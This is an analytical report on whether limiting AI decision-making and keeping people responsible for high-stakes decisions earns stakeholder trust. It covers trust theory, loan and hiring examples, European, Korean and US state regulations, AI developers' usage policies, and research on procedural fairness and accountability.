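# Limits on AI and Human Control of High-Stakes Decisions as a Condition for Stakeholder Trust

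## The claim and the terms it rests on

Firms now use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen job applicants, help read medical scans and estimate whether borrowers will repay, and each firm must choose which decisions the software may make alone. Companies, advisers, pollsters and governments commonly claim that a firm keeps the trust of its stakeholders (anyone with an interest in what it does, from customers to regulators) only if it sets clear limits on what AI may decide and leaves high-stakes decisions to people. A high-stakes decision is, roughly, one that can seriously affect someone's rights, health, money, work or liberty, though the exact definition varies between laws and companies.

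Many firms already describe themselves in these terms. According to Business Standard's *Time to train humans to keep AI in check*, banks let software calculate a borrower's probability of default but insist that judging credit remains a human task. Unilever, the consumer goods company, screens job applications with AI and leaves the final choice to managers. At the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, physicians review the software's output.

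The claim is that people who see a limit on AI will trust the firm more, and that the person whom the limit puts in charge will catch the AI's mistakes. Either part could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

### Who makes the claim

Several of the claim's loudest advocates sell related products or services. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, publishes surveys on AI and trust. Its *Building trust into AI and AI agents from day one* advertises risk assessments, governance policies, monitoring and assurance (testing a company's statements about its own responsible use of AI). Salesforce sells AI agents, software that carries out tasks as well as giving advice. It says that it provides a minimum level of trust and safety, and that customers then choose how much freedom an agent gets and when it must hand a matter to a human. In TechRadar's *The hidden vigilance tax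 of AI in customer experience*, the chief executive of HGS EMEA, a contact-centre company, argues that AI should assist contact-centre staff rather than replace them.

Advisory firms use pollsters' figures in their work. PA Consulting, for example, cites a 2025 survey by the public-relations firm Edelman in which 49% of people worldwide trusted AI as a technology and 44% felt comfortable with businesses using it. Some academic polling also involves advisory firms. The University of Melbourne's survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, which KPMG (2025) published, is part of a collaboration between the two that began in 2020.

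Governments have less commercial interest at stake. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced voluntary guidance for firms that deploy agents. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, the guidance asks firms to limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and to set checkpoints at which a human must approve. The law firm CMS says in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* that the authority behind the guidance hopes to build a "trusted and safe" ecosystem of agents.

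A seller's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at what a figure measures, but it is not evidence that the figure is wrong.

### Three readings

The words "only if" carry a lot of weight, and advocates do not all mean the same thing by them.

On the strictest reading, limits are necessary for trust. Steve Chase, KPMG's global head of AI, makes nearly the same claim in KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026), writing that there is "no trust without governance that keeps pace". A well-documented group of firms that let AI make high-stakes decisions with no stated limit, and that people trust anyway, would refute this reading.

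Another reading is that limits are sufficient, so a firm that adopts them can expect trust to follow. *Taking a Responsible Approach to AI*, by the sustainability adviser BSR, comes close to this. It says that companies with a responsible approach to AI "will strengthen stakeholder confidence", although such an approach covers much more than limits. Any firm that people still distrust despite its clear, well-publicised limits counts against this reading. One can reject it and still hold that limits are necessary for trust. Berger and McDermott, reporting on panel discussions at the University of Notre Dame in 2025, call transparency, security and auditability critical but not enough on their own, and say that human accountability is what creates confidence.

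On the weakest reading, which is also the most plausible at the outset, limits are one cause of trust among several, alongside the firm's record, the system's accuracy and the kind of decision involved. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and concluded that technical features alone do not explain them. Attitudes also vary with the sector, its history and people's trust in the institutions that use the technology. To support this reading, a researcher has to vary only the limit, preferably by randomly assigning who sees it, and measure how much trust changes. If several good experiments found no change, that would refute it. Such experiments are a minority of the existing research. Nearly 60% of the studies in the review relied on surveys, and 12.4% used survey experiments.

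A KPMG survey of 2,110 senior executives shows how little an ordinary survey can settle. KPMG classed about 11% of their organisations as "AI leaders" because they had scaled AI up, reported real business value from it and ran it across their workflows. Among leaders, 81% said they had the capabilities and governance to manage AI risk at scale, compared with 63% of the rest. KPMG infers that mature governance is a condition that enables scale. But 19% of leaders did not report having it, so it is not strictly necessary, and it is not sufficient either, since 63% of the others reported having it. The correlation could also arise because a firm that already profits from AI has both the money and the motive to build controls. Nor does the survey measure stakeholder trust, because it relies on executives' accounts of their own success and did not ask customers or employees whom they trusted.

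Causation can run backwards in a second way, because distrust leads companies to set limits. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that companies use AI in more of their operations while trusting it less to act on its own. Every wholesale firm surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look up information but not take actions. Comparing firms at a single moment might therefore reveal the tightest limits where trust is lowest, but this wouldn't show whether limits help.

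### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the research takes its definition of trust from management scholars who were writing about people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness is based on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them.

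In the model, trust is an attitude, and taking a risk is a separate step. A person takes the risk only if their trust is greater than the risk they perceive, so a customer with the same opinion of a bank throughout might open a savings account there but not let its software judge a mortgage. Trust is also different from predictability. An employee who can predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news will keep quiet for that reason. Trust is different from cooperation too, because people deal with parties they distrust when some outside control would punish bad behaviour. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build trust with controls, since a control that removes the risk may win a customer's business without changing the customer's trust.

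Trustworthiness is whether the other party deserves trust. Mayer and colleagues break it into ability (skill in the matter at hand), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person accepts). Ability in particular may not carry over from one task to another. A bank that guards deposits well may be poor at judging credit. Mayer and colleagues therefore insist that the question "Do you trust them?" must also specify "to do what?"

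People can base their trust only on the ability, benevolence and integrity they perceive, and they may perceive wrongly. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a paper on AI ethics, calls trust calibrated when it matches the trustworthiness of its object, and notes that an untrustworthy person may be trusted and a trustworthy one distrusted. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) calls these errors unfounded trust and mistakenly denied trust.

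Suppose a bank's website reassures applicants that a loan officer reviews every refusal, and then the number of applications grows. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment* warns that a team used to reviewing 50 AI-assisted decisions a day may soon face 500, at which point review can turn into approval without anyone deciding that it should. For a single officer working eight hours, the time per file would fall from just under ten minutes to just under one, so the officer just clicks "confirm". This is nominal review, which exists on paper but seldom examines or changes the AI's output, and the bank now has trust it does not deserve. Now suppose the bank keeps the same statement on its website but hires more officers and gives them time and authority, and they reverse bad refusals every week. If residents remember an old scandal and borrow elsewhere, the bank still lacks the trust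 it deserves.

So far we have discussed trust in the bank, but stakeholders could also trust the software. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) treats trust in AI as a stakeholder's attitude towards a system. Some philosophers think this is a mistake. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises Ryan's argument that trust, in the full sense, depends on the other party's motives, such as goodwill. Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it has no motives. Mayer and colleagues likewise restrict their definition to parties whom the truster sees as acting by choice.

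Trusting an AI system is different from trusting the firm that uses it, and a firm may try to exploit the difference. International Business Times Australia's *AI Safety for Business* recounts how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for its own website. People's opinions of the system and the firm do still affect each other. Biały and colleagues report that trust in an institution can substitute for trust in its AI, so a patient may accept a diagnostic tool mainly because they trust the health service.

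Reliance means using a system or acting on what it produces. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) points out that reliance may follow trust but need not, and that people can rely on a system they trust very little or not at all. A borrower with only one bank within reach will apply there whatever she thinks of it. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), a study of people using a real application, therefore distinguishes trust from accepting an output and from adopting the system. Rising use of a firm's AI shows that people rely on it but doesn't establish that they trust it.

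### What each stakeholder risks

A loan applicant risks being wrongly refused. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, and usually knows the least about how it was made. A job applicant is in much the same position. An employee may lose a job to the software, or keep the job and be held responsible for the software's errors. Investors risk money. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) gives them a way to compare companies' AI governance and to anticipate where companies will face regulation and legal liability. A regulator is responsible for public safety, and members of the public may be harmed by a failure even if they have never dealt with the firm.

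These parties may want different limits and disagree about which decisions are serious. IBM's *AI decision-making* quotes an interviewee, Pearce, who considers AI lending decisions relatively low-stakes because, at worst, borrowers default and the company has to go to court, whereas a mistake in prioritizing patients could kill someone. This is a fair account of the lender's losses, but it leaves out applicants who should have received a loan and were turned down.

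### One loan application, four arrangements

Suppose Ana asks a bank for a $12,000 loan to replace the car she drives to work. The software estimates her chance of default at 8%, above the bank's cut-off of 6%. The estimate is too high because the software treated a gap in her income as unemployment when she was on parental leave.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides the process from the estimate to the letter that tells Ana the result into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The 8% is a prediction and "refuse" is a recommendation. The arrangements below differ in who makes the decision and who carries it out.

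With a **human in the loop**, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. If the software recommends refusing Ana a loan, no letter goes out until a loan officer opens the file and signs. The officer will find the mistake in time if they read the file and telephone Ana, but probably not if they have only a minute to spare. Ekaterina Abramova, who teaches at London Business School, argues in the school's *Who's in charge?* that approving large volumes of automated decisions at speed does not count as control.

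With a **human on the loop**, the system acts while a person monitors it. Ana gets her refusal within seconds. An officer monitoring the day's decisions can reverse it if her case stands out among hundreds, but by then she may have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate.

With a **human over the loop**, people set the objective and the rules, then later check the results in bulk. Nobody looks at Ana's file. In a quarterly audit, the bank may find that applicants with a gap for parental leave repay better than the software predicts, and it may correct the model, which helps the next applicant. In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, Sharma advises boards to do something close to this for the thousands of small decisions that agents make, governing what the system aims at rather than each step it takes. For high-stakes actions, Sharma still wants fixed points where the system pauses until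 a human authorises the action.

Firms use these labels loosely. In a KPMG (2026) survey, 52% of respondents named a "human-in-the-loop" model as their main way of reducing the risk from agents. The question described a person who validates outputs without overseeing each action or decision. An earlier KPMG survey, covered by Cybersecurity Dive, used the same label for employees who validate every output. Ana would have reason to ask which meaning her bank intends.

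**Bounded autonomy** combines these arrangements. The system acts alone inside stated limits, and a person must decide anything outside them. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI Knows Its Limits* says a firm has to specify what the agent may decide, what evidence it must collect, when it must pass the case to a person, and who remains accountable. Extreme Networks' *Beyond Human in the Loop*, from a company that sells networking equipment, proposes widening the limits in stages. The system starts by only making suggestions, then acts with explicit approval, and acts alone within set limits once its record justifies it. Outright prohibitions are also common. In September 2026, 49% of the organisations in a US survey by KPMG had defined high-risk scenarios in which AI may not decide autonomously.

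Ana's bank might let the software approve any loan under $10,000 where the estimated chance of default is below 3%, and send everything else to an officer. An officer would then decide her application and make every refusal. A bank that judges stakes by its own losses, as Pearce does, might instead have officers check the large approvals, where its money is at risk, and let the software refuse people without human review. Both banks could truthfully advertise that a person makes the high-stakes decisions.

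## What counts as a high-stakes decision

The two banks Ana might use disagree about which lending decisions are high-stakes, and each advertises its own definition. Governments and the AI companies whose models many firms rent have begun to overrule such definitions. They define high-stakes decisions in three ways, which they often combine.

The simplest way to define high-stakes decisions is to list domains. If hiring, credit and medicine are on the list, any decision in those fields is high-stakes, without anyone having to measure the harm. Lists are quick to apply but crude. A rule about "employment" could cover software that books interview rooms, and a list will miss dangerous uses that nobody had thought of when it was written.

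Defining a high-stakes decision by its effect on a person works in any field. But someone has to set how large that effect must be, and that is usually the firm making the decision.

The third way is a case-by-case risk assessment. Before using a system, a firm or agency asks what could go wrong, for whom, and how likely that is. This fits the facts of each case best, but two honest assessors may disagree, and people like Ana rarely see the assessment.

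A rule must also define how much the software has to contribute to a decision for the rule to apply. Some laws apply only when no person takes a real part in the decision, while others apply when software influences the person who decides. The laws differ most on this point, since most lists contain the same few fields.

### Europe's effect test and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The law's introductory notes give two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and recruiting without any human intervention. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person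 makes it necessary, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result.

A lender might try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by buying a score from another company, having an employee type "refused", and saying that a human decided. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in December 2023. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method in outline, withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. Otherwise the law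 would have a gap, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would not have to explain it either, since the decision was the lender's.

A decision can be made before anyone signs anything. It is less clear how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications, which made the case easy. A lender whose loan officer departs from the score a third of the time would be much harder to classify.

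Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the effect test, defining a "significant decision" as one with a legal or similarly significant effect, but loosens the rules on automating such decisions. Since February 2026, firms have been allowed to automate most of them if they tell the person affected, hear objections and provide human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so it would still count if a clerk typed "refused" without reading the file.

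### Lists, and who may leave them

Annex III of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. In employment, it covers systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". In lending, it covers systems that assess creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. A developer can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people by automatically evaluating traits such as their finances or performance at work. A tool that scores applicants therefore remains high-risk even if its role is small.

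Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems for human control. The people in charge must be able to understand the systems' limits, override or stop them, and stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when there is reason to doubt it). For most systems, the Article does not require a person to approve each result, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, could be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

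These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them (Euronews, 2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then set the date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It exempts systems already in use on those dates unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to comply. The regulation does not amend the GDPR, so Article 22 applies in the meantime.

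South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines a list of fields with an effect test. It defines "high-impact" AI as AI that operates in a listed field and may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. The fields include energy, health care, and judgments such as hiring and loan screening. Firms must tell users in advance that they are dealing with such a system and must have people supervise it. Each firm assesses its own systems and may ask the science ministry for confirmation. The ministry has read the category narrowly, treating a person's involvement in the final decision as a reason to exclude a system. It has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it issues fines.

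The United States has no general federal law of this kind. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, binds federal agencies but not companies. It classifies AI as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, safety, or access to credit or employment. A system can qualify even if a person is involved in the decision. The memorandum lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing for a particular system. Agencies had a year to test high-impact systems, arrange human oversight and offer appeals where appropriate.

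### California and Colorado

Two American states list nearly the same domains but treat human involvement in opposite ways. Both sets of rules take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

California's rules, made under its consumer privacy law, cover "significant decisions" that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or health care. They apply only if a firm uses technology to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. They do not apply if the person deciding knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. A firm covered by the rules must give notice beforehand, explain its use of the technology on request, and in many cases let people opt out. It can often offer an appeal to a human instead of the opt-out.

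The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers "consequential decisions" in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. The new law covers a system if its output "materially influences" a decision, which means the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or narrowing the options. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that having a person review every output does not by itself exempt a firm. Another law firm, ZwillGen, suggests that the law might not cover a company's system if reviewers examine every output alongside the underlying inputs and apply their own judgment, since the output might then not have influenced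 the outcome.

The state's detailed rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, make that argument harder to win. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes a rule under which a score or ranking that the employer reviews before or while deciding is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision. In Staney's reading, an employer who disputes this presumption needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had, and whether they had authority to disagree.

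While the rules were being drafted, the technology industry group CCIA (2026) objected that Colorado's threshold is far lower than California's and could disrupt routine business. The objection has some merit. A Colorado firm that pays for careful review may owe the same notices as one whose reviewers barely look, so it has less reason to pay. California rewards careful review, but that also gives firms a reason to put someone at the end of the process and call it human involvement. A regulator would then have to find out what that person did.

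Colorado sets standards for reviewing a decision when someone asks for it to be reconsidered. The reviewer must have training and authority, consider the primary evidence, and be someone who "does not default to the system output". This comes close to a legal ban on review in name only, but the right to review exists only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the factors that determine what is reasonable include the potential harm, the cost of review and the availability of qualified staff, and a company that refuses a review must justify the refusal with specific evidence.

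Colorado cannot enforce any of this yet. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to stop the law. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has until mid-December, 28 days after the rules are adopted, to ask the court to block the law. The attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

### What the AI companies require

AI developers also set limits in the usage policies that their customers accept, and these apply even where no such law exists.

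| Policy | Domains named | Human review | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (October 2025) | Employment, housing, education, credit, insurance, law, medicine, essential government services, critical infrastructure, product safety, national security, migration, policing | Required for high-stakes decisions | Not part of this rule |
| Anthropic (September 2025) | Law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, journalism | A qualified professional must review the output before it is final | Required |
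| Google (December 2024) | Employment, health care, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare, as examples | "Human supervision" of decisions that materially harm someone's rights | Not part of this rule |

OpenAI's list is the longest and resembles the EU's. Only Anthropic's list includes journalism, and only Anthropic requires both review and disclosure, but it applies these requirements to outputs that reach consumers and not to dealings between businesses. Google combines a list with a test of the decision's effects. Its word "supervision" could describe someone who monitors a system without checking individual decisions. All three policies are contracts between a developer and its customer. A rejected job applicant normally could not enforce them, and might never learn which company's model the employer used.

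### Who rejected the 450?

An article in Chief Talent Officer, a publication for personnel managers, describes an employer with 600 applicants for one job. A screening tool ranks the applications, and the 450 it rates as poor fits never reach the hiring manager. She considers the other 150, meets eight of them and offers one the job. Such screening is common, and in a 2022 survey cited in the article, 64% of human-resources professionals said their tools automatically filter out unqualified applicants.

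The process contains 600 decisions, one about each applicant, and in 450 of them no person looked at the file. The employer would probably say that a human made the decision, which is true of the hire but not of those 450 decisions.

| Rule | Did a person decide about the 450? | Consequence for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK rules | No | Lawful with notice and human intervention on request, if the tool uses no sensitive data |
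| EU AI Act | No, but coverage does not depend on it | From December 2027, trained staff must oversee the tool |
| California privacy rules | No | From January 2027, notice, and possibly an opt-out or a human appeal |
| Colorado | No, but coverage does not depend on it | Notice, an explanation within 30 days, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| US federal memorandum | No, but coverage does not depend on it | Binding only if the employer is a federal agency |
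| South Korea | No, though a person makes the final hire | Unclear whether the tool is "high-impact" |
| OpenAI's policy | No | Breach |
| Anthropic's policy | No | Breach, if a hiring tool counts as consumer-facing |
| Google's policy | No | Breach, unless someone supervises the tool |

The employer could dispute some of these answers. Under the GDPR, it might argue that it could not fill the post without automatic screening. Europe's data protection authorities accept this argument in their guidelines for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. It is much less convincing for 600, which one person could read in 50 hours at five minutes each. In California, the employer might argue that the only "significant decision" was the hire, but the tool had already denied 450 people the job before the manager opened the queue.

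Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* discusses California's separate employment rules, which also apply discrimination law to automated systems that only help a person decide. The manager's role would therefore not exempt the tool from these rules. California can thus treat the same tool differently under two sets of rules.

It is less clear whether the tool decided about the 150 applicants who reached the manager. If she read their files and formed her own view, she made the decision. But if she simply invited the eight with the highest scores, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that the tool also decided about the other 142. Colorado's adopted rules avoid this problem by covering both output that a decision-maker reviews and output that narrows what she sees, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance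 Considerations For Employers* (2026). Under those rules, the employer would owe explanations to all 599 people it turned down if the ranking influenced every outcome.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) described this arrangement to job seekers as "AI screens applicants first, human decides" and counted it as human involvement. That is a fair description of the whole process, but most of the 450 would probably not recognise their own experience in it.

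According to Chief Talent Officer, the judge in the American case *Mobley v. Workday* let discrimination claims proceed against a company that sells screening software, on the theory that employers may have delegated to it the task of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court has not yet ruled on liability.

### Five criteria and three hard cases

Most of these rules share a few considerations. Article 7 of the AI Act lists several that the Commission must weigh before adding a use to Annex III, including how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether anyone can reverse it.

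Severity is what one person stands to lose. Reversibility is hard to judge because a decision may be reversible in principle but not in practice. An employer could reconsider any of the 450 rejected applicants, but the applicants don't know that software rejected them, and someone else will soon have the job. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who described big decisions as ones that transform a life and often cannot be undone. Ji also argues that a system's authority often begins before any final decision, when it turns merit into a score or opportunity into a threshold.

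The effect on rights is separate from severity. A lender that refuses Ana because of her ethnicity has wronged her even if another bank gives her the same loan an hour later. Article 7's list does not include speed, but speed matters because a fast system can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. It also limits which kinds of human control are possible.

Rankings show that an output's stakes depend little on its form. Colorado's law excludes search and product recommendations but includes rankings that affect who gets a job. A ranking is in effect a decision when there is a cut-off or when the reader stops partway down the list. If only the top 150 applicants reach the manager, the 151st is rejected, even if their score is almost identical to the 150th's.

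The same price can be serious for one person and minor for another. Suppose the bank offers Ana her $12,000 over five years at 14% interest instead of 9%. She would pay about $30 more a month, or $1,800 in total. She may be able to afford that, but if she can't, the bank has in effect refused her the loan. Colorado's law counts a worse price as consequential only if it is likely to limit or effectively deny access, and European guidelines on Article 22 are similar. The AI Act lists the pricing of life and health insurance but not car insurance. This is easy to administer, but it is hard on someone who needs a car to get to work.

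Triage ranges from ordering complaints in a call centre to ordering patients in an emergency department. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk. Colorado excludes routine customer-service triage unless it materially influences access to a covered service. High-stakes decisions do not always call for a human in the loop. If a doctor must approve every place in the emergency department queue, a patient with a heart attack may wait longer. It may be safer to let the software move patients up at once and require a person's approval only to move them down.

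### A million small harms

All the effect tests above measure the effect on one person, so they can miss small harms spread across many people. Total harm is roughly the number of decisions times the share that are wrong times the loss from each error.

Suppose a bank's software wrongly triggers a foreclosure that costs a family $300,000. This would count as serious under every rule that covers lending. Now suppose an insurer's software overcharges a million customers by $3 each when it renews their car insurance. The total loss is $3 million, ten times the family's loss, but no customer has lost enough to meet an effect test, and a $3 difference does not deny anyone insurance.

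Adding up losses in this way can miss what is bad about them. Losing $300,000 can ruin a family, while hardly anyone notices losing $3. The problem is greater when the loss isn't money. If a call-centre tool makes 52,560 people wait ten minutes longer, they lose a year between them, but few would call this as bad as wrongly jailing one person for a year. So the total cannot replace the test of what happens to each person, but it can serve as a second test, which a firm can fail even when it passes the first.

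Severe harm to one person and small harm to many people need different kinds of human control. A foreclosure justifies having someone read the file before anything happens. If an insurer overcharges customers by $3 across a million renewals, reading every renewal at one minute each would take almost 17,000 hours, and a reviewer looking at a single bill would probably not notice the extra $3. Checking a random sample of 1,000 renewals against the insurer's own pricing rules would take about 17 hours and would almost certainly expose the overcharge.

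## Arguments for and against expecting limits to build trust

Checking 1,000 renewals would show the insurer that it was overcharging, but its customers would trust it more only if they knew about the check and cared about it. Advocates give several reasons to expect that people care. These reasons lead to different predictions, and some imply that a firm would gain trust by only pretending to review its software's decisions.

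### Fair procedure

The most developed argument for expecting limits to build trust is based on perceived fairness. People trust an institution more when they think its procedures are fair, even if it decides against them, and they think a procedure is fairer when a person makes the decision. Therefore a firm that leaves high-stakes decisions to people will gain trust, even among those it turns down.

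Good evidence supports the first premise. In the 1980s New Jersey sent car-accident lawsuits worth up to $15,000 to short arbitration hearings, whose result either side could reject. Officials expected this to save time by keeping cases away from trial. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reports that cases took longer instead, because the share that ended in a private settlement fell from 92% to 45%. People who would have settled chose a hearing, and they rated telling their side as more important than winning or saving money. In a later study of arbitration in American federal courts, litigants' decisions to accept an award depended more on how fair they thought the hearing was than on the size of the award (the standardised coefficients were 0.47 and 0.20). This is a correlation, but it concerns what people did, not just what they told an interviewer.

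Trust also affects how fair a procedure looks. MacCoun reviews a long dispute about courts and governments and concludes that fair procedures make an authority seem legitimate, and that legitimacy in turn makes its procedures seem fair. If this is also true of banks, a trusted bank will get more credit for human review than a distrusted bank that does the same review.

The second premise is much weaker. The litigants valued a chance to speak and respectful treatment, and a loan officer who reads Ana's file and signs it gives her neither. The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker, who began this research in the 1970s, distinguished two kinds of control. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) explain in *An integrative framework* that process control is how far people can present evidence before the decision, while decision control is how far they can determine the result. Ana has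 no decision control at either bank. She gets some process control if the officer calls to ask her about the gap in her income, but none if the officer approves the software's refusal without contacting her. Ji similarly complains that researchers who study human oversight ask whether the official using the software judges well, but tend to neglect whether the person being judged can question anything.

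Researchers also disagree about why people value a fair procedure. Thibaut and Walker thought people want to present evidence because it makes a good result more likely. On this account, an appeal is valuable because it corrects errors. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in the 1980s that people also learn from a procedure where they stand in a group. Someone who listens politely and without bias shows that the other person counts, and this has value even if the result is the same.

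The two accounts differ on how a tool's error rate should affect the value people place on appeals. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 qualified applicants, and appeals rescue half of them, or 5 people. If the tool wrongly rejects 30, appeals rescue 15. If people value appeals only for correcting errors, they should value them about three times as much in the second case, and not at all if the tool never errs. If they value being heard, the error rate should make little difference. The accounts also differ on what happens when people learn that reviewers almost never change a result. People who want errors corrected should stop valuing the review, but those who want respect may still value it if the reviewer really listened.

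Older research gives some support to Lind and Tyler, because people judge a procedure fairer when they have a chance to speak, even if it comes too late to change the decision. But the two accounts are hard to separate in practice. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* asked people in El Salvador about a procedure for seeking redress when someone has violated their rights. Their views of its neutrality, its trustworthiness and the standing it gave them affected how fair they thought it was through both resource and relational concerns, since an official who respects someone is also more likely to give them what they are owed. Wang and colleagues, who tested the two accounts on job seekers, also point out that applicants may doubt that appeals work well in a system that makes many mistakes. Applicants might therefore not value an appeal more as errors rise,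 even if they care only about having errors corrected.

Procedures also cannot make every decision seem legitimate. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, showed people descriptions of companies' automated decisions and asked how legitimate each one was. Notices and impact statements generally didn't help. An appeal made bad outcomes seem more legitimate, but most of this benefit disappeared if the software had used a factor such as race or the day of the week. Legitimacy is not quite the same as trust, but the result suggests that a company cannot make up for an indefensible model by letting people appeal.

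If respect explains most of the effect, a firm could gain trust by using a courteous reviewer who never changes a decision. MacCoun warns that people's concern for voice and dignity leaves them open to manipulation, and review in name only is an obvious way to exploit that concern.

### Someone to answer for the decision

The accountability argument is that people are more willing to accept a risk when somebody will have to answer for the harm. Nobody can punish software or make it explain itself in court. A firm therefore gives people a reason to trust it when it names a person responsible for each high-stakes decision, because that person can lose a job or a licence.

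In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* lists accountability as one of several reasons people accept AI more readily when a human is involved. People may also expect the human to notice errors, consider individual circumstances, explain the result or change it. Each of these expectations can be wrong. For example, a doctor who approves an AI diagnosis may be unable to explain it and may lack the authority to overrule it.

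Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, compares people in that position to the crumple zone of a car, which protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a human "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions", and so protects the firm and the technology.

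*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not take. The hospital blames the nurse whose job is to check the chatbot, and the company that built it disclaims responsibility for what happens later. The paper finds the same pattern in accounts of the Chernobyl disaster, where the operators took much of the blame for the failure of a larger system.

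A person normally deserves blame only if they knew enough to see the problem and could have done something about it. An officer with one minute per file may meet neither condition. Software can also take away a person's ability to act while leaving them in the role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, but an AI system left some participants with only four, two or one. Participants did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible when it had left them a single option. So when an overseer can no longer reasonably be held responsible, the responsibility doesn't automatically move to whoever took the choice away.

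Training does not fully solve automation bias either. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the EU law's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A course on automation bias does not help an officer resist it if they still have only a minute per file, though it does make them easier to blame for errors.

The crumple zone shows that naming a person is not enough, though it doesn't refute the accountability argument. That person needs time, information and authority, and the firm must remain liable. A firm can also be accountable without a human in the loop. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's advice, and the customer got his remedy even though no employee had approved that advice. A bank that promised to compensate every wrongly refused applicant would arguably be more accountable to Ana than one that printed an officer's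 name on her letter.

### When a promise carries information

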